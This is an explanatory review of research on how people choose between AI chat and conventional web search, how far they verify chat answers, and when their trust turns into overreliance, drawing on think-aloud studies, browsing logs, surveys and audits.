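# Using AI chat together with web search: how people choose between them and when they trust chat answers too much

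## What does it mean to combine AI chat with web search, and how is it studied?

A person who wants to know whether melatonin helps with jet lag can look it up online using conventional search or AI chat. In conventional search, the person types a few words into a search engine such as Google and gets a ranked list of links to web pages. In chat, a conversational AI system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers the question in written prose. Many people now use both, and researchers study which one they choose, how thoroughly they check the chat's answers, and when their trust is misplaced.

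AI chat and web search require different work from the user. A search for "melatonin jet lag" might return a health service's advice page, a medical review, a magazine article and a shop that sells melatonin. The searcher has to decide which to open, notice that the shop has a reason to say melatonin works, and piece together an answer from pages that may disagree about the dose.

A chat system gives a conclusion at once, perhaps "Yes, for many travelers, if they take it close to bedtime at the destination." It has already selected and combined the information, out of the user's sight. The user then has to judge whether the answer is true and whether it leaves anything out, such as a warning for people on other medicines. This takes less time than searching but can be harder to do well, because the clues that help a searcher (who wrote the page, what the site sells, whether the next page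 agrees) are missing or can be found only by opening a citation. But the user can follow up with the details of a particular flight and get advice fitted to it, which perhaps no page in the search results offers.

### Four arrangements

Researchers call the form in which a person looks for information a modality. People currently combine the two modalities discussed here, chat and conventional search, in four ways.

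The first is a combined interface, which puts chat beside a list of search results on one screen. The traveler can read the chat answer and look at the links next to it. A study at the University of Regensburg observed people using such an interface.

In the second, the search engine writes a summary and places it above its results, as Google does with AI Overviews. The summary appears by default, but only for some queries. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and got a summary for 51.5% of the 5,000 that best represent what real users type. In one set, queries written as questions produced a summary 86.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for keyword versions of the same queries, so "Does melatonin help with jet lag?" is more likely to produce a summary than "melatonin jet lag".

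The third is a chat system that searches the web itself and cites the pages it used. Examples are ChatGPT's search function and Google's AI Mode, a conversational search interface that replaces the usual results page with an AI answer. These systems still show links, but as support for an answer the user has probably read first.

The fourth needs no special software. The user keeps two separate services open and moves between them, carrying the question across by hand.

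Real products cross these boundaries. In July 2026 Google's chief executive announced that the company had merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), so a 2025 study of AI Overviews describes a page that has since changed.

Combining chat and search could lead to what information scientists call a panmodal system, which would offer several modalities and help the user move between them or combine them without losing track of the task. It might answer the traveler's yes-or-no question in chat, then show a list of medical pages once the conversation turned to drug interactions. Placing chat next to a result list falls well short of that, because the user still has to work out which of the two suits the question.

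### How a chat answer comes out of web pages

Chat systems run on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text. On its own, a model answers from what it learned in training. A web-grounded system, as *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes it, retrieves information from the web when a request comes in, and the model then writes an answer from that information. Typically, the system turns the question into one or more search queries, fetches pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the original question. The answer can therefore cover events that happened after the model's training ended.

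The answer can still be wrong, because each step can fail. The search may return a supplement seller's blog. The model may blend two pages that recommend different doses, drop the condition about bedtime, or fill a gap from its training data. It may also cite a page that does not support the sentence. Grossman and colleagues point to earlier work on older systems in which 25% of citations did not support the sentence they accompanied.

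The summary and the ordinary results also draw on mostly different pages. When Grossman and colleagues pooled the sources from an AI Overview and from the result list below it, only 18% on average appeared in both. Checking the summary against the links below it is therefore a good way to get a second opinion but a poor way to find out where the summary came from. AI Overviews also varied more than the ordinary results when the researchers ran the same query twice, so two travelers with the same question may be judging different answers.

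### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system's answers are accurate. Reliance is acting on an answer, whether or not the person believes it. The two usually occur together, but a traveler who doubts the chat's advice to take a pill might still take it because it is cheap and probably harmless.

Whether reliance is a mistake depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the right answer is that melatonin helps if the traveler takes it near bedtime at the destination, and the wrong answer is that the time of day makes no difference.

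| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance: takes melatonin at bedtime | Underreliance: dismisses good advice |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance: takes it at any hour | Appropriate rejection: looks elsewhere |

A study that counts only overreliance (accepting wrong answers) can make rejecting every answer look like good judgment, and one that counts only underreliance (rejecting correct answers) can do the same for accepting every answer.

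Calibration is the match between how much people trust answers and how often those answers are right. Someone who expects nine in ten answers to be correct, from a system that gets nine in ten correct, is well calibrated. They may still accept the wrong answer, because knowing the overall rate does not reveal which answer is wrong. Finding it takes verification, which is any step taken to test an answer, such as judging its source or comparing it with another. Pre-task confidence, or how sure people are of their own answer before they look anything up, also matters for who verifies.

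### What each kind of evidence can show

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they search. This is the most direct way to learn their reasons, such as why they skipped the chat or what made an answer look suspicious. But the samples tend to be small, and people may take more care when they have to explain themselves to a researcher than they would at home.

Randomized experiments assign people by chance to different conditions, such as chat or conventional search, so a difference in results comes from the condition and not from the kind of person who likes chat. In a laboratory, researchers can also choose questions with known answers, or plant errors, and count how many people accept wrong answers. These studies are somewhat artificial because participants don't have to act on the answers in real life. Experiments can also examine products that people already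 use, as one on Google's AI Overviews did.

Browsing records are logs of the web pages that a panel of people visit. Shi and colleagues used desktop records from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, covering at least 168,467 active US households each month from October 2024 through July 2025. Such records show ordinary behavior on tasks people chose for themselves. They are well suited to counting zero-click searches, after which the user opens none of the links, and referrals, which are visits to a website from a link in a chat or a results page.

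Browsing logs leave out a great deal, though. Comscore's records did not contain what people typed into ChatGPT, so Shi and colleagues inferred the setting of each session from the other sites the household visited in the fifteen minutes before and after it. Even identifying a referral takes some reconstruction from timestamps and the data a browser passes along when someone follows a link. Households also choose when to start using ChatGPT, and whatever prompted them to start may have changed their searching too. Most importantly for questions of trust, the logs do not show whether anyone believed an answer or whether it was right, so they cannot be used to fill in any cell of the table above.

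Surveys can cover a whole population cheaply and are the only practical way to ask about attitudes at that scale, but they rely on people knowing and reporting their own behavior accurately. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. Since a tenth were unsure whether they ever read the summaries, people's recollections of how carefully they checked them may also be unreliable.

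Audits such as the one by Grossman and colleagues involve no users, so they can establish what a system would show people but not how people respond.

### Why the age of the system matters

Much of the early research on trust in chat used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022, or similar systems, with no web access or citations. Studies of ChatGPT from 2023 predate ChatGPT Search, which OpenAI introduced for paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, extended to free users with accounts that December, and opened to people without accounts on February 5, 2025.

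Models have become much more accurate since the older studies, but that does not mean every problem those studies found has shrunk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 30 answers in 100 wrong and users accept 80% of the wrong ones. They end up with 24 false beliefs. If a later system gets only 5 wrong, and users accept 95% of those because of its good record, they end up with about 5. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong answers that users accept, has risen, but the number of false beliefs has fallen by about four-fifths, so reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

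Calibration also changes with the system's accuracy. A person who trusted 80% of the first system's answers trusted it too much, since only 70% were right, but the same level of trust would be too low for the second system.

Citations also change the task. When chat answers had no links, a user who wanted to verify one had to leave the chat and start a new search. Now the source may be one click away, which makes checking easier, but seeing links could also reassure people enough that they feel no need to check. Users have changed too, since nearly everyone was new to AI chat in early 2023, while by late 2026 many have years of experience with where it fails. An old result about GPT-3.5 is therefore good evidence of how people treated fluent, unsourced answers from an unfamiliar system, but researchers have to test whether it applies to current systems.

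### How widely people use each

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, about half used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although the wording of the question changed slightly between the two years (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Looking things up is a large part of this use. Across six countries, the share of people using generative AI weekly to find information more than doubled in a year to 24% (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 2025).

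The companies report that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and that AI Mode has passed 1 billion monthly users. AI Overviews reach over 2.5 billion people a month, according to a Google figure in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The AI Overviews figure mostly reflects how many people use Google, since people get AI Overviews without having to choose them.

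In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, partly because Fry defined a search in two different ways. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes his counting rule as "Every time you ask a question and go search the web". But according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026), he also described a search as anything a user would once have taken to a traditional search engine. ChatGPT searches the web for many prompts without being asked. Conversely, as Shi and colleagues note, OpenAI leaves out requests that ChatGPT answers without searching, such as defining a term, though people often use Google for these.

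Fry gave no figure for Google, no time period and no region. Ehsan collects lower estimates from firms that analyze search traffic. Ahrefs put ChatGPT at about 12% of Google's volume for traditional search queries in February 2026, and seoClarity put it at 7.5%. Ahrefs could reach nearly a fifth only by counting every ChatGPT prompt, including requests for code and writing help.

All of these ratios are also hard to use for comparing chat with conventional search. Pichai credits AI Mode with increasing the number of Google queries overall, so Google's side of the comparison seems to include a good deal of chat. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, so a query is not a constant unit. Google is also not obviously losing the searches that ChatGPT gains, since Pichai said in October 2026 that Google's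 queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

European regulators now treat ChatGPT as a search engine. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed it as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, which sets its strictest duties for the largest platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that a service counts as a search engine under this law if people can use it to look through the whole web, at least in principle, and that ChatGPT met this test once it had web access. The new duties apply to the search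 function. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks this function poses, including those to elections, to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

Most people who use AI chat still use conventional search too. In August 2025, 95.3% of ChatGPT's users also visited Google, while 14.3% of Google's users visited ChatGPT, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb in Search Engine Land's *Nearly all ChatGPT users still rely on Google*. These monthly totals cannot show whether anyone used both for the same question.

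## What do people do when chat and search sit side by side?

In two linked studies, researchers watched people work with a combined interface to see how they used chat and search on a single question. One study, in 2023, had 10 participants, and the other, published in 2025, had 22. The chat in both studies used versions of GPT-3.5 and neither searched the web nor showed its sources.

### Ten students in March 2023

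Capra and Arguello (2023), in *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, built their own system because Microsoft's and Google's were still open only to limited groups of users. The left side of the screen showed an ordinary search page with results from Bing, and the right side showed a chat window. Whatever a student typed into the search box also went to the chat as a prompt, so a chat answer appeared even if the student hadn't asked for one. Questions typed into the chat did not change the search results. Each chat answer could include up to five linked phrases, and clicking one launched a web search for that phrase. These links were not citations, because the chat had not taken its answer from the pages the search found.

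The participants were nine women and one man, all students at a large US university. They had up to 20 minutes for each of three tasks: learning about osmosis and diffusion to help a relative with a biology exam, choosing the five best metrics for judging a stock, and setting out where people agree and disagree about income disparity in the US. They thought aloud, took notes, recorded a short video about what they had learned, and then answered interview questions about the chat.

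Some people hardly used the chat, and one fast, practiced searcher ignored it in all three tasks. Others used it to settle small questions that came up during a search. One student reading a web page about a stock metric began to doubt the metric, and asked the chat about its limitations instead of starting another search. Another common approach was to start by asking the chat for definitions and a list of subtopics, then look up the subtopics one at a time with conventional search.

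The students liked getting a short answer that pulled the material together. One said that searching for research articles on income disparity would have returned many studies on separate aspects of the problem, leaving the reader to synthesize them. But the students also complained that the answers were too general, and one found that rewording a question barely changed the reply. Many objected that the chat gave no sources.

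### Distrust in words, reliance in practice

Most of the students said they did not trust the chat, but they still took search terms from its output, checked what they found on web pages against it, and sometimes pasted it straight into their notes.

Searching for a term that the chat has suggested is consistent with distrusting it, because the search is an easy way to check whether the suggestion is any good. Capra and Arguello counted the many searches of this kind as a healthy sign. Pasting the chat's answers is harder to reconcile with distrust. The student who gave the flattest "no" when asked about trusting the chat began copying its answers into the notes when time ran short on the stock task. That student relied heavily on the chat despite trusting it little, seemingly because of time pressure.

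Capra and Arguello also worried about what they call trust transference, in which trust carries over from familiar facts to unfamiliar ones. If the chat lists three causes of income disparity and the reader recognizes two of them as true, the reader may also believe the third, even though the model could have made it up.

This inference is weaker for a language model than for a human expert, who probably draws on the same knowledge for all three answers. The facts a reader already knows tend to be ones that many texts repeat, and a model is most likely to get those right. So checking them gives the reader little evidence about the facts they can't check.

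That people carry trust over in this way is a plausible hypothesis, but there is little evidence for it. The three-causes case is the researchers' own illustration, and nobody planted a false item to see who would accept it. Two students said they trusted the chat more when it agreed with what they already knew, but they also felt they should check its answers on unfamiliar topics, which is the opposite of carrying trust over.

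Several students also assumed that the chat was summarizing the search results next to it, but the model was writing from its training. The layout encourages this mistake, and anyone who makes it will take agreement between the two panels as a sign that the chat has summarized the results accurately.

Capra and Arguello acknowledge that they worked quickly to have something to show at a conference. They collected the data in one week, and one of them analyzed it alone in a few days. They did not grade the chat's answers, so the study can show whether students relied on the chat, but not whether they relied on it too much. The students were also good at judging sources, and a less skilled group might have relied on the chat more.

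### Twenty-two people and four health questions

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, reused the 2023 code with minor changes and newer GPT-3.5 models, and gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions with known answers:

- Do antioxidants help female subfertility (difficulty in conceiving)?
- Do sealants prevent dental decay in the permanent teeth?
- Does melatonin help treat and prevent jet lag?
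- Does traction, which pulls the bones of the spine apart, help low back pain?

The questions come from a set of ten that Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues compiled for *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017). The correct answers follow reviews by Cochrane, an organization that pools the clinical trials on a treatment and judges the quality of the evidence. For *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (2022), Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler tried the ten questions on 28 people and kept the four on which most were unsure.

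Mayerhofer and colleagues recruited participants mainly through mailing lists at the University of Regensburg and people those participants knew. Half were women, and the average age was 29. Seven were students, two were working on doctorates, and the rest included a doctor, a yoga instructor and a retiree. For each question, participants rated their familiarity with the topic, answered yes or no, and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 7. They then used the search panel, the chat panel or both, as they liked, while thinking aloud over a video call. Afterwards they answered the question and rated their confidence again.

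| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants | No | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Sealants | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Melatonin | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |
| Traction | No | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |

(The paper's discussion misnumbers some of the questions, at one point describing sealants and melatonin as the unfamiliar ones, but its tables are consistent.)

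After looking things up, people answered the questions on sealants and melatonin almost perfectly. But the number with the right answer fell from 14 to 8 on antioxidants and from 13 to 3 on traction. Confidence rose on every question, and most on the two where accuracy fell.

Across all 88 sessions (22 people with four questions each), people gave 56 right answers before looking anything up and 54 afterwards, while their average confidence rose from about 2.5 to about 5.5. The early right answers are weak evidence of knowledge, because someone who answers a yes-or-no question with a confidence of 1 is guessing, and guessers are right about half the time. On the traction question, people mainly replaced a guess with a firm belief, usually a false one, rather than losing knowledge.

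People also become more confident when there is no chat. Bink and colleagues showed 96 people pages of search results, some with a wrong answer in a box at the top. When the boxed answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 32.3%, while confidence rose from 3.36 to 4.89 on the same seven-point scale. Looking something up seems to make people feel surer, whatever they find.

### Who used chat, search or both

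Mayerhofer and colleagues noted for each session whether the person used search only, chat only or both. They published percentages, which convert into these numbers of people:

| Question | Search only | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants | 27% (6) | 14% (3) | 59% (13) |
| Sealants | 32% (7) | 32% (7) | 36% (8) |
| Melatonin | 36% (8) | 27% (6) | 36% (8) |
| Traction | 23% (5) | 5% (1) | 73% (16) |

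People split fairly evenly on the questions about sealants and melatonin. They mostly used both chat and search on the questions about antioxidants and traction, and few used only chat. A statistical test comparing the two pairs of questions gave a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the pairs were alike.

People's confidence before the task followed a similar pattern, averaging 3.47 in chat-only sessions, 2.46 in search-only sessions and 2.2 in sessions with both. Only the difference between chat-only sessions and sessions with both was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that confident people prefer chat to search (p = 0.12 for that comparison). Whether someone's first answer was right made no visible difference to which tools they used.

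People who are already fairly sure may want only a quick confirmation and get it from the chat, while unsure people keep looking. But confidence also varied by question. People felt surest about sealants, and sealants also had the most chat-only sessions, so some of the gap would appear even if an individual's confidence had no influence.

The published tables allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference comes from which questions people were answering. Assigning every session the average confidence for its question gives averages of 2.93 for chat-only sessions and 2.32 for sessions with both chat and search. This gap is about 0.6, compared with an actual gap of about 1.3, so by this estimate the questions account for nearly half of the difference. The rest may reflect individual confidence, or something else that varied between people.

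Mayerhofer and colleagues see a conflict between this result and the 2023 study, in which students said chat was most useful for unfamiliar topics. They suggest that open-ended learning tasks have different requirements from yes-or-no questions. That may be so, but their figures conflict with the earlier study less than it seems. People used the chat, alone or with search, in 33 of 44 sessions on antioxidants and traction and 29 of 44 on sealants and melatonin. They used it at least as often on the less familiar questions, but were less willing to rely on it alone.

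### Why people switched

Many people typed keywords into the search box and full questions into the chat. When a search went badly, they reworded it, but in the chat they usually moved on to a new question. A single chat answer often defined the treatment, explained the condition and gave a verdict, which took several steps with search. Nobody used the chat to come up with search terms, although some of the 2023 students had, perhaps because a yes-or-no question already contains most of the words a searcher needs.

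People usually switched from search to chat because their searches had not turned up what they wanted. Eight people switched for this reason, twelve times in all. One said, about going back to the chat, that "reading everything seems too much."

People went from chat back to search for a different reason, to check the answer. They did not usually leave because the chat had failed to answer, since it always produced something that fitted the question. One participant remarked that chatbots sometimes make things up and also entered the whole question into search.

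This asymmetry probably matters for trust. People can easily see when search results are off the point, but a bad chat answer looks much like a good one. One man found that web pages on back pain dealt mostly with causes and treatments in general and hardly mentioned traction, while the chat gave him what he called "a pretty clear answer". He accepted the chat's answer, which was wrong. The lack of attention to traction on the web pages may have been a hint that it is not much of a treatment, but that kind of hint is hard to notice when there is a direct answer in the next panel.

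People also turned to the chat because of their experience during the session. Another participant, who had struggled to piece together an answer from several pages, said he had come to like the chat and that its answers were "much more reliable", but he got that question wrong.

### What people checked

The researchers coded four ways of checking from what people said and did. The table shows in how many sessions each appeared.

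| Way of checking | Search only (26 sessions) | Chat only (17) | Both (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging where information came from | 16 | 0 | 27 |
| Deciding which of several sources was better | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Looking for agreement between sources | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Comparing with what they already knew | 7 | 0 | 15 |

Participants checked an answer only once across 17 chat-only sessions, partly because the chat showed no sources for them to judge. None of them asked it where its information came from. They could still have compared its answers with what they already knew, but no one visibly did. One participant noticed that the source was missing and said this made the answer impossible to verify, but still declared "100%" trust in the chat.

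The one exception was a participant who asked the chat which studies show that antioxidants help and ended up with the right answer. The result is encouraging, but the method is risky when the model has no web access, because it can invent studies as easily as it invents facts.

According to the paper, checking was more common when people used both panels, but much of that is because there were more such sessions. People judged the source in 60% of the sessions with both panels and 62% of the search-only sessions. Having the chat there did not make people look harder at web pages, although it gave them one more thing to compare those pages with.

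People also varied a great deal. Two of the 22 checked something on every question, and five never checked at all.

Across the 88 sessions, using at least one of the four checking tactics had almost no correlation with ending up with a correct answer (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Checking could still have helped somewhat on each question. The chat-only sessions had almost no checking but were mostly about sealants and melatonin, which nearly everyone got right, and that alone lowers the correlation across all four questions.

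Weak checks are another likely reason. The most common check was a quick judgment of a website's name or reputation, which does not test the claim itself. Seven people also considered a page's age, and one rejected a 2017 article as too old. That rule would also exclude the 2013 Cochrane review that settles the traction question.

Finally, the counts depend on one researcher's reading of the transcripts. Two people coded a sample transcript and refined their definitions until their agreement reached 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them then coded the rest. A participant who checked something silently might not appear in the table. Twenty-two people are too few to show how common checking is in general. A larger study, such as the 199-person experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), is better suited to that question.

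### A worked example: did search and chat do equally well?

Overall, people who used only search were right in 20 of 26 sessions (77%), and people who used only chat were right in 13 of 17 (76%). Those who used both were right in 21 of 45 (47%). If we take these figures at face value, search and chat work equally well alone, and combining them makes people less accurate.

The paper warns that people used both chat and search mostly on the questions they knew least about. The following recalculation, which uses the paper's published percentages but does not appear in it, separates the two questions that most people got wrong, antioxidants and traction, from the other two.

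Start with sealants and melatonin. All 22 people were right about sealants, and 21 of 22 were right about melatonin, so there was only one wrong answer in 44 sessions. There were 13 chat-only sessions on these two questions. If all 13 were right, they account for every correct answer that chat-only users gave, which leaves none for the four chat-only sessions on antioxidants and traction. If the one wrong answer came from a chat-only user, that leaves one. The same subtraction works for the other groups:

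| Sessions with a right answer | Search only | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four questions | 20 of 26 | 13 of 17 | 21 of 45 |
| Sealants and melatonin | 14 or 15 of 15 | 12 or 13 of 13 | 15 or 16 of 16 |
| Antioxidants and traction | 5 or 6 of 11 | 0 or 1 of 4 | 5 or 6 of 29 |

On the two hard questions, people who used only search were right about half the time, and people who used only chat were right once at most. The two groups' overall scores were equal because the chat-only group had easier questions. Hard questions made up 24% of chat-only sessions, compared with 42% of search-only sessions. If each group had faced an equal mix of hard and easy questions and kept its success rate on each kind, people who used only search would have scored about 73%, people who used only chat between 50% and 59%, and people who used both about 58%.

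This doesn't show that chat misleads people on hard questions. The chat-only success rate comes from just four sessions, and is either 0% or 25% depending on one of them. The 25% figure has some support, because the paper describes its one chat-only check as a success on the antioxidant question. (That participant also seems to have been looking at a web article at the time, so even the label "chat only" is a bit doubtful.) Even if the true split was the most lopsided one the tables allow, 6 of 11 against 0 of 4, assigning six right answers at random among those 15 sessions would leave all four chat-only sessions wrong about 9% of the time.

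The deeper problem is that people chose for themselves what to use, and more data of the same kind would not fix that. Someone who quickly finds a clear and correct web page has no reason to open the chat, so they count as a search-only success. Someone who finds a confusing set of pages may turn to the chat for help, and they count under "both" if the answer is still wrong. In that case, the difficulty led the person to use both panels, and using both did not cause the error. Only a randomized experiment could show whether using both panels makes errors more likely.

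The 88 sessions are also not independent, because each person contributed four. Someone who likes the chat on one question is likely to use it again on the next, so a few people could account for most of the 17 chat-only sessions. The paper's tests treat every session as if it came from a different person, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. This affects the p-values given above for the choice of panel and the paper's test of whether that choice was related to answering correctly (p = 0.015).

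Mayerhofer and colleagues also compare their overall success rate of 61.4% with the roughly 65% that Bink and colleagues found for the same questions with conventional search, and see no sign of a significant decline. But Bink's participants only looked at a fixed page of ten results, five correct and five incorrect, and could not open any of them. Their accuracy before seeing the page was 69.8%. Their result is a poor baseline for deciding whether adding chat to search does harm, though it is a reasonable one for an experiment on how people judge results pages. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reports that a study of learning with a similar interface found more learning immediately after the task, so combining chat and search may help with some other kinds of task.

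### Both failed questions have the answer "no"

The two questions people got wrong are the only two whose correct answer is "no". This matters because web search results about treatments lean heavily toward "yes". Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 81% of the top ten results for such a search on a major engine said the treatment helps, and only 7% said it does not. In their own experiment, results pages that leaned toward wrong information cut people's accuracy from 43% to 23%.

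Ryen White's *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013) found that people searching for answers to yes-or-no health questions also favor information that supports "yes" more than the true answers warrant. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* found that when searching changes people's minds, the change is more likely to be toward "yes".

The Regensburg data show the same drift. Converted from right and wrong back into yes and no, participants' answers were "yes" in 46 of 88 sessions before they looked anything up and in 76 of 88 afterwards. The near-perfect results on sealants and melatonin therefore may not show that people learned to tell good evidence from bad. Someone who came away from every search believing that the treatment works would have scored 100% on those two questions and 0% on the other two. Because there were only four questions, and the "no" questions were also the less familiar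 ones, we can't tell whether people failed because the topics were hard or because the answer was negative. For the same reason, "hard" in the recalculation above may just mean "negative".

One of the two "no" answers is doubtful. Pogacar and colleagues' label for antioxidants dates from 2017 or earlier. Cochrane's later review, *Antioxidants for female subfertility* (Showell, Mackenzie-Proctor and colleagues, 2020), covers 63 trials and concludes that antioxidants may benefit subfertile women, though the evidence is of low to very low quality. It estimates that if 19% of women would have a baby without antioxidants, between 24% and 36% would have one with them. In March 2026 Cochrane's editors noted that journals had retracted seven of the included studies, but they remained confident in the review's conclusions.

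The fairest answer today is probably "uncertain", but participants could not choose it. Some who changed from "no" to "yes" may have read newer evidence than the label is based on. Scoring "yes" as right would turn the fall from 64% to 36% into a rise from 36% to 64%.

The traction question is a sounder test because "no" is still the right answer. Cochrane's *Traction for low-back pain* reviews 32 trials and finds little or no effect on pain, daily functioning or return to work. The fall from 13 correct answers to 3 is therefore the study's most solid evidence of people becoming more confident and more often wrong. It provides almost no evidence about relying on chat alone, because only one of the 22 participants did so on this question, while 16 used chat and search together.

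## What makes someone turn to chat for one question and to search for another?

Studies disagree about whether people use chat more when they know a topic or when they don't. In the Regensburg study, Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people who used only chat started out more confident in their answer than those who used both panels, though still not very confident (3.47 out of 7, compared with 2.2). But the students in Capra and Arguello's study thought chat was most useful for unfamiliar topics. A third group, made up of programmers, preferred conventional search when they knew little.

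### What the programmers did

In *To Search or To Gen?*, Yen, Sultanum and Zhao (2024) interviewed eight programmers in their twenties who used AI coding tools about 12 times a week. The programmers described 28 recent problems for which they had used both ChatGPT and web search.

Participants used search in unfamiliar areas because they feared they lacked "the knowledge to verify correctness" of what ChatGPT wrote. They also skimmed results pages to find the right words for a prompt. They used ChatGPT in areas they knew, for instance to recall the details of a programming interface they had used before. They also tended to search while a problem was vague and to use ChatGPT once they had defined it.

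Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate using chat at all from using chat alone. The Regensburg participants used chat at least as often on the less familiar questions, but usually added search. Capra and Arguello's students also combined the two on topics they didn't know. The programmers did the same, usually starting with search, and 26 of their 28 problems took more than two rounds of searching and prompting. (Yen and colleagues had asked for cases involving web search, so the interviews can't show how often programmers use ChatGPT alone.)

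That leaves the question of why people who feel surer are more willing to stop at chat.

### Three explanations for the confidence effect

Mayerhofer and colleagues suggest that the form of the task matters. Perhaps people use chat for closed (yes-or-no) questions when they feel confident and for open ones when they feel lost. The programmers in Yen and colleagues' study don't fit this well. They preferred search when they felt lost, even though Yen and colleagues classed 21 of the 28 problems as open-ended.

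A study of learning allows a closer look, because it recorded many small queries within one open-ended task. Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025), in *Search+Chat*, gave 20 undergraduates a combined interface, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the chat, and 40 minutes to learn about osmosis and diffusion. They then sorted the queries by purpose. The largest groups, and the yes-or-no checks, came out like this:

| Purpose of the query | Typed into search (131 in all) | Typed into chat (170 in all) |
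|---|---|---|
| Overview of a topic | 39 | 22 |
| Explanation or clarification | 17 | 54 |
| Telling two concepts apart | 19 | 27 |
| Checking a yes-or-no hypothesis | 10 | 21 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their students, like the programmers, preferred search when they knew little and chat for specific questions. I put less weight on the overview row than they do, because the system also sent anything typed into the search box to the chat, which replied with a paragraph of background. A student who searched for "diffusion" therefore got a chat overview without asking for one. Thirteen of the 20 students said they used the chat to get a basic understanding at the start.

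The evidence that students preferred chat for yes-or-no questions is also weaker than it looks. The paper tests whether each kind of query was split evenly between the chat and search panels, but students typed more into the chat overall, so an uneven split doesn't by itself show a preference. Yes-or-no checks made up 12% of chat queries and 8% of search queries, a gap that could easily be chance (p is about 0.18). The evidence that they preferred chat for explanations is much stronger, since requests for them made up 32% of chat queries and 13% of search queries. Wanting an explanation therefore probably influenced these students' choice more than having a yes-or-no question did.

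Another possibility is that confidence reflects how easy the task is. People feel surer about easy questions, and the first tool they try gives a clear answer, so they stop. Based on the estimate in the previous section, this could account for nearly half the gap between chat-only sessions and sessions that used both chat and search.

The higher confidence in chat-only sessions is hard to explain by easy questions alone. If easy questions simply let people stop early, those who stopped after using only search should also have felt more confident, and they didn't particularly. Based on the questions people were answering, we would expect average confidence to be 2.61 in search-only sessions and 2.93 in chat-only sessions. The actual averages were 2.46 and 3.47. The extra confidence with chat is only half a point across 17 sessions, though, and could still be luck.

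The explanation that best fits this pattern is that people who feel surer of their answer only want quick confirmation, which chat gives in one step. Nine of the 20 students in Yang and colleagues' study used chat to verify something, one of them to "confirm my thoughts on the topics".

The Regensburg transcripts offer little support for the idea that people use chat to confirm answers they already have. Nobody in the chat-only sessions visibly compared the chat's answer with their own, though they may have done so silently.

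The programmers themselves gave a different reason. They felt safe using ChatGPT for topics they knew because they could spot a bad answer. That makes sense for someone with years of experience, but less so for the Regensburg participants, whose confidence was often little better than a guess.

### An experiment that would separate them

To find out whether confidence itself affects the choice between chat and search, researchers would need to change people's confidence while keeping the question the same. They could give everyone a short health quiz, then tell a random half that they had done well and the other half that they had done badly, regardless of their real scores. Half of each group would then get a closed version of the same question ("Does traction help low back pain?") and half an open one ("What is known about traction for low back pain?"). Everyone would be free to use chat,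 search or both. Afterwards, the researchers would tell participants that the quiz feedback had not been based on their scores.

| If the real cause is | Raising confidence should |
|---|---|
| An easy task | Change nothing, because the task is the same |
| A wish for quick confirmation | Lead to more chat-only sessions, with prompts that include the person's own answer |
| Closed against open questions | Lead to more chat use on the closed version and less on the open one |

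Testing whether confidence affects how often people use only chat would take far more people than the studies so far have had. People used only chat in about a fifth of the Regensburg sessions. If that share were 20% in one confidence group and 30% in another, researchers would need roughly 290 people in each group, each answering one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers should also measure how much people trust the chat. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) starts from the idea that people's use of outside information depends on their confidence in both themselves and the AI. It cites an earlier study of chess in which players' self-confidence mattered more than their confidence in the machine when they decided whether to accept its moves.

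That result applies only loosely here. The chess players were deciding whether to take advice they already had, while someone choosing between chat and search has already decided to look for help. Low self-confidence is a reason to seek help, but it doesn't favor either tool. The choice between them should depend on how much the person trusts chat compared with web pages.

### The type of task and the stakes

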